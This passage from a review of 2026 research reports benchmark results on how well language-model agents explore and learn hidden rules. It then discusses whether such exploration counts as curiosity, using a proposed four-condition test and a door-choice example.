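Several tests from the second half of 2026 used much stronger models. In *ExplorationBench* (2026), ten systems had to learn the rules of an artificial programming language and an artificial logic from experiments and partly wrong manuals. In the programming language, for example, a hidden rule alters every number, so an instruction to print 100 prints 127. Each system ran its own experiments for four rounds and then attempted 70 new tasks without tools. On the programming language, no system scored above 15.7 per cent before exploring, and the best run, by Claude Opus 5, reached 89.0 per cent afterwards. Systems given the same number of turns but no experimental results scored between 0.5 and 11.0 per cent.

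Strong models can explore an unfamiliar environment very effectively, but not all of them do so reliably. Three runs of GPT-5.6 Sol ended between 73.8 and 88.1 per cent, while three runs of Kimi K3 ranged from 5.7 to 79.0 per cent. The correlation between systems' ranks in the programming language and their ranks in the logic was only 0.35. This is only weak evidence against a general skill of exploration, because there were just ten systems and such variation between runs would make any ranking less reliable.

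*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on decisions governed by a hidden rule that changed partway through without warning. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3 and GPT-6 Sol 61.9. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran the most experiments, an average of 113 to Gemini's 88, but scored only 52.9. When the agents could also keep the evidence from cases they had already decided, the average score rose by 9.4 points.

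Wang and colleagues' agents mainly had trouble getting the right evidence, whereas Engländer and colleagues' agents already had a solution in front of them. The two findings are compatible, because the agents in the first study knew what they were trying to find out. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) reports a similar result for agents looking for an item someone has mentioned in conversation. Most of the strong models chose the right item once they found it, and Gemini 3 Flash did best because it searched more widely. Claude Opus 4.7 searched more sparingly and was slightly less accurate.

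The strongest models are ahead on harder discovery problems. In *Unsatz* (2026), which tests scientific discovery without specifying the form of the answer, GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of 80 worlds and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. No other agent solved more than 24, although some used nearly as much of their budgets as GPT-6 Astra did. Language-model agents are still weak at physical search. In a simple task from *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026), a robot arm has to find a peg by trying to grasp it in different places, and then insert it. Claude Opus 5.5, controlling the arm through code, did worse than a policy trained specially for such tasks, which succeeded about 78 per cent of the time.

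None of these tests leaves an unexpected solution lying around, so they don't settle whether the newest models would open one.

### Is it curiosity?

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that language-model agents explore randomly and not out of curiosity. A model's weights stay fixed while it works. Making its output more random, sampling many answers or giving it stored notes changes what the model reads or how one draws answers from it, but leaves the model itself as it was. They would call an agent curious only if it meets four conditions:

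- it predicts how the environment will respond to its actions
- its predictions improve with what it observes
- it chooses actions because it expects them to improve its predictions
- it keeps the improvement after the observations have dropped out of the text it can read

An agent with open-ended curiosity would also choose its own questions. Amayuelas and colleagues cite results from Engländer and colleagues as evidence that current agents observe without learning.

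Exploration with fixed weights need not be random. A Bayes-optimal policy is a fixed rule that turns a history of observations into an action, and Mikulik and colleagues' networks followed such a rule almost perfectly with fixed weights. The systems in *ExplorationBench* also learned a great deal from their own experiments without changing their weights. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that a model can improve its predictions by reading its own record, and that this could satisfy the first two conditions. They still object that reward, not the prospect of learning, determines what the agent does, and that whatever it has learned disappears with the record.

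For the third condition, Amayuelas and colleagues propose a useful test, which is to offer the agent actions that are about equally good for the task and see whether it prefers the more informative one. Suppose an agent can open one more door. The left door holds 6 coins, and the right door holds 8 or 4 at even odds. Both are worth 6 coins on average, but only the right door would teach the agent anything. An agent that is curious in their sense would open the right door. A Bayes-optimal agent would be indifferent, because it has no later openings in which to use what it learns.
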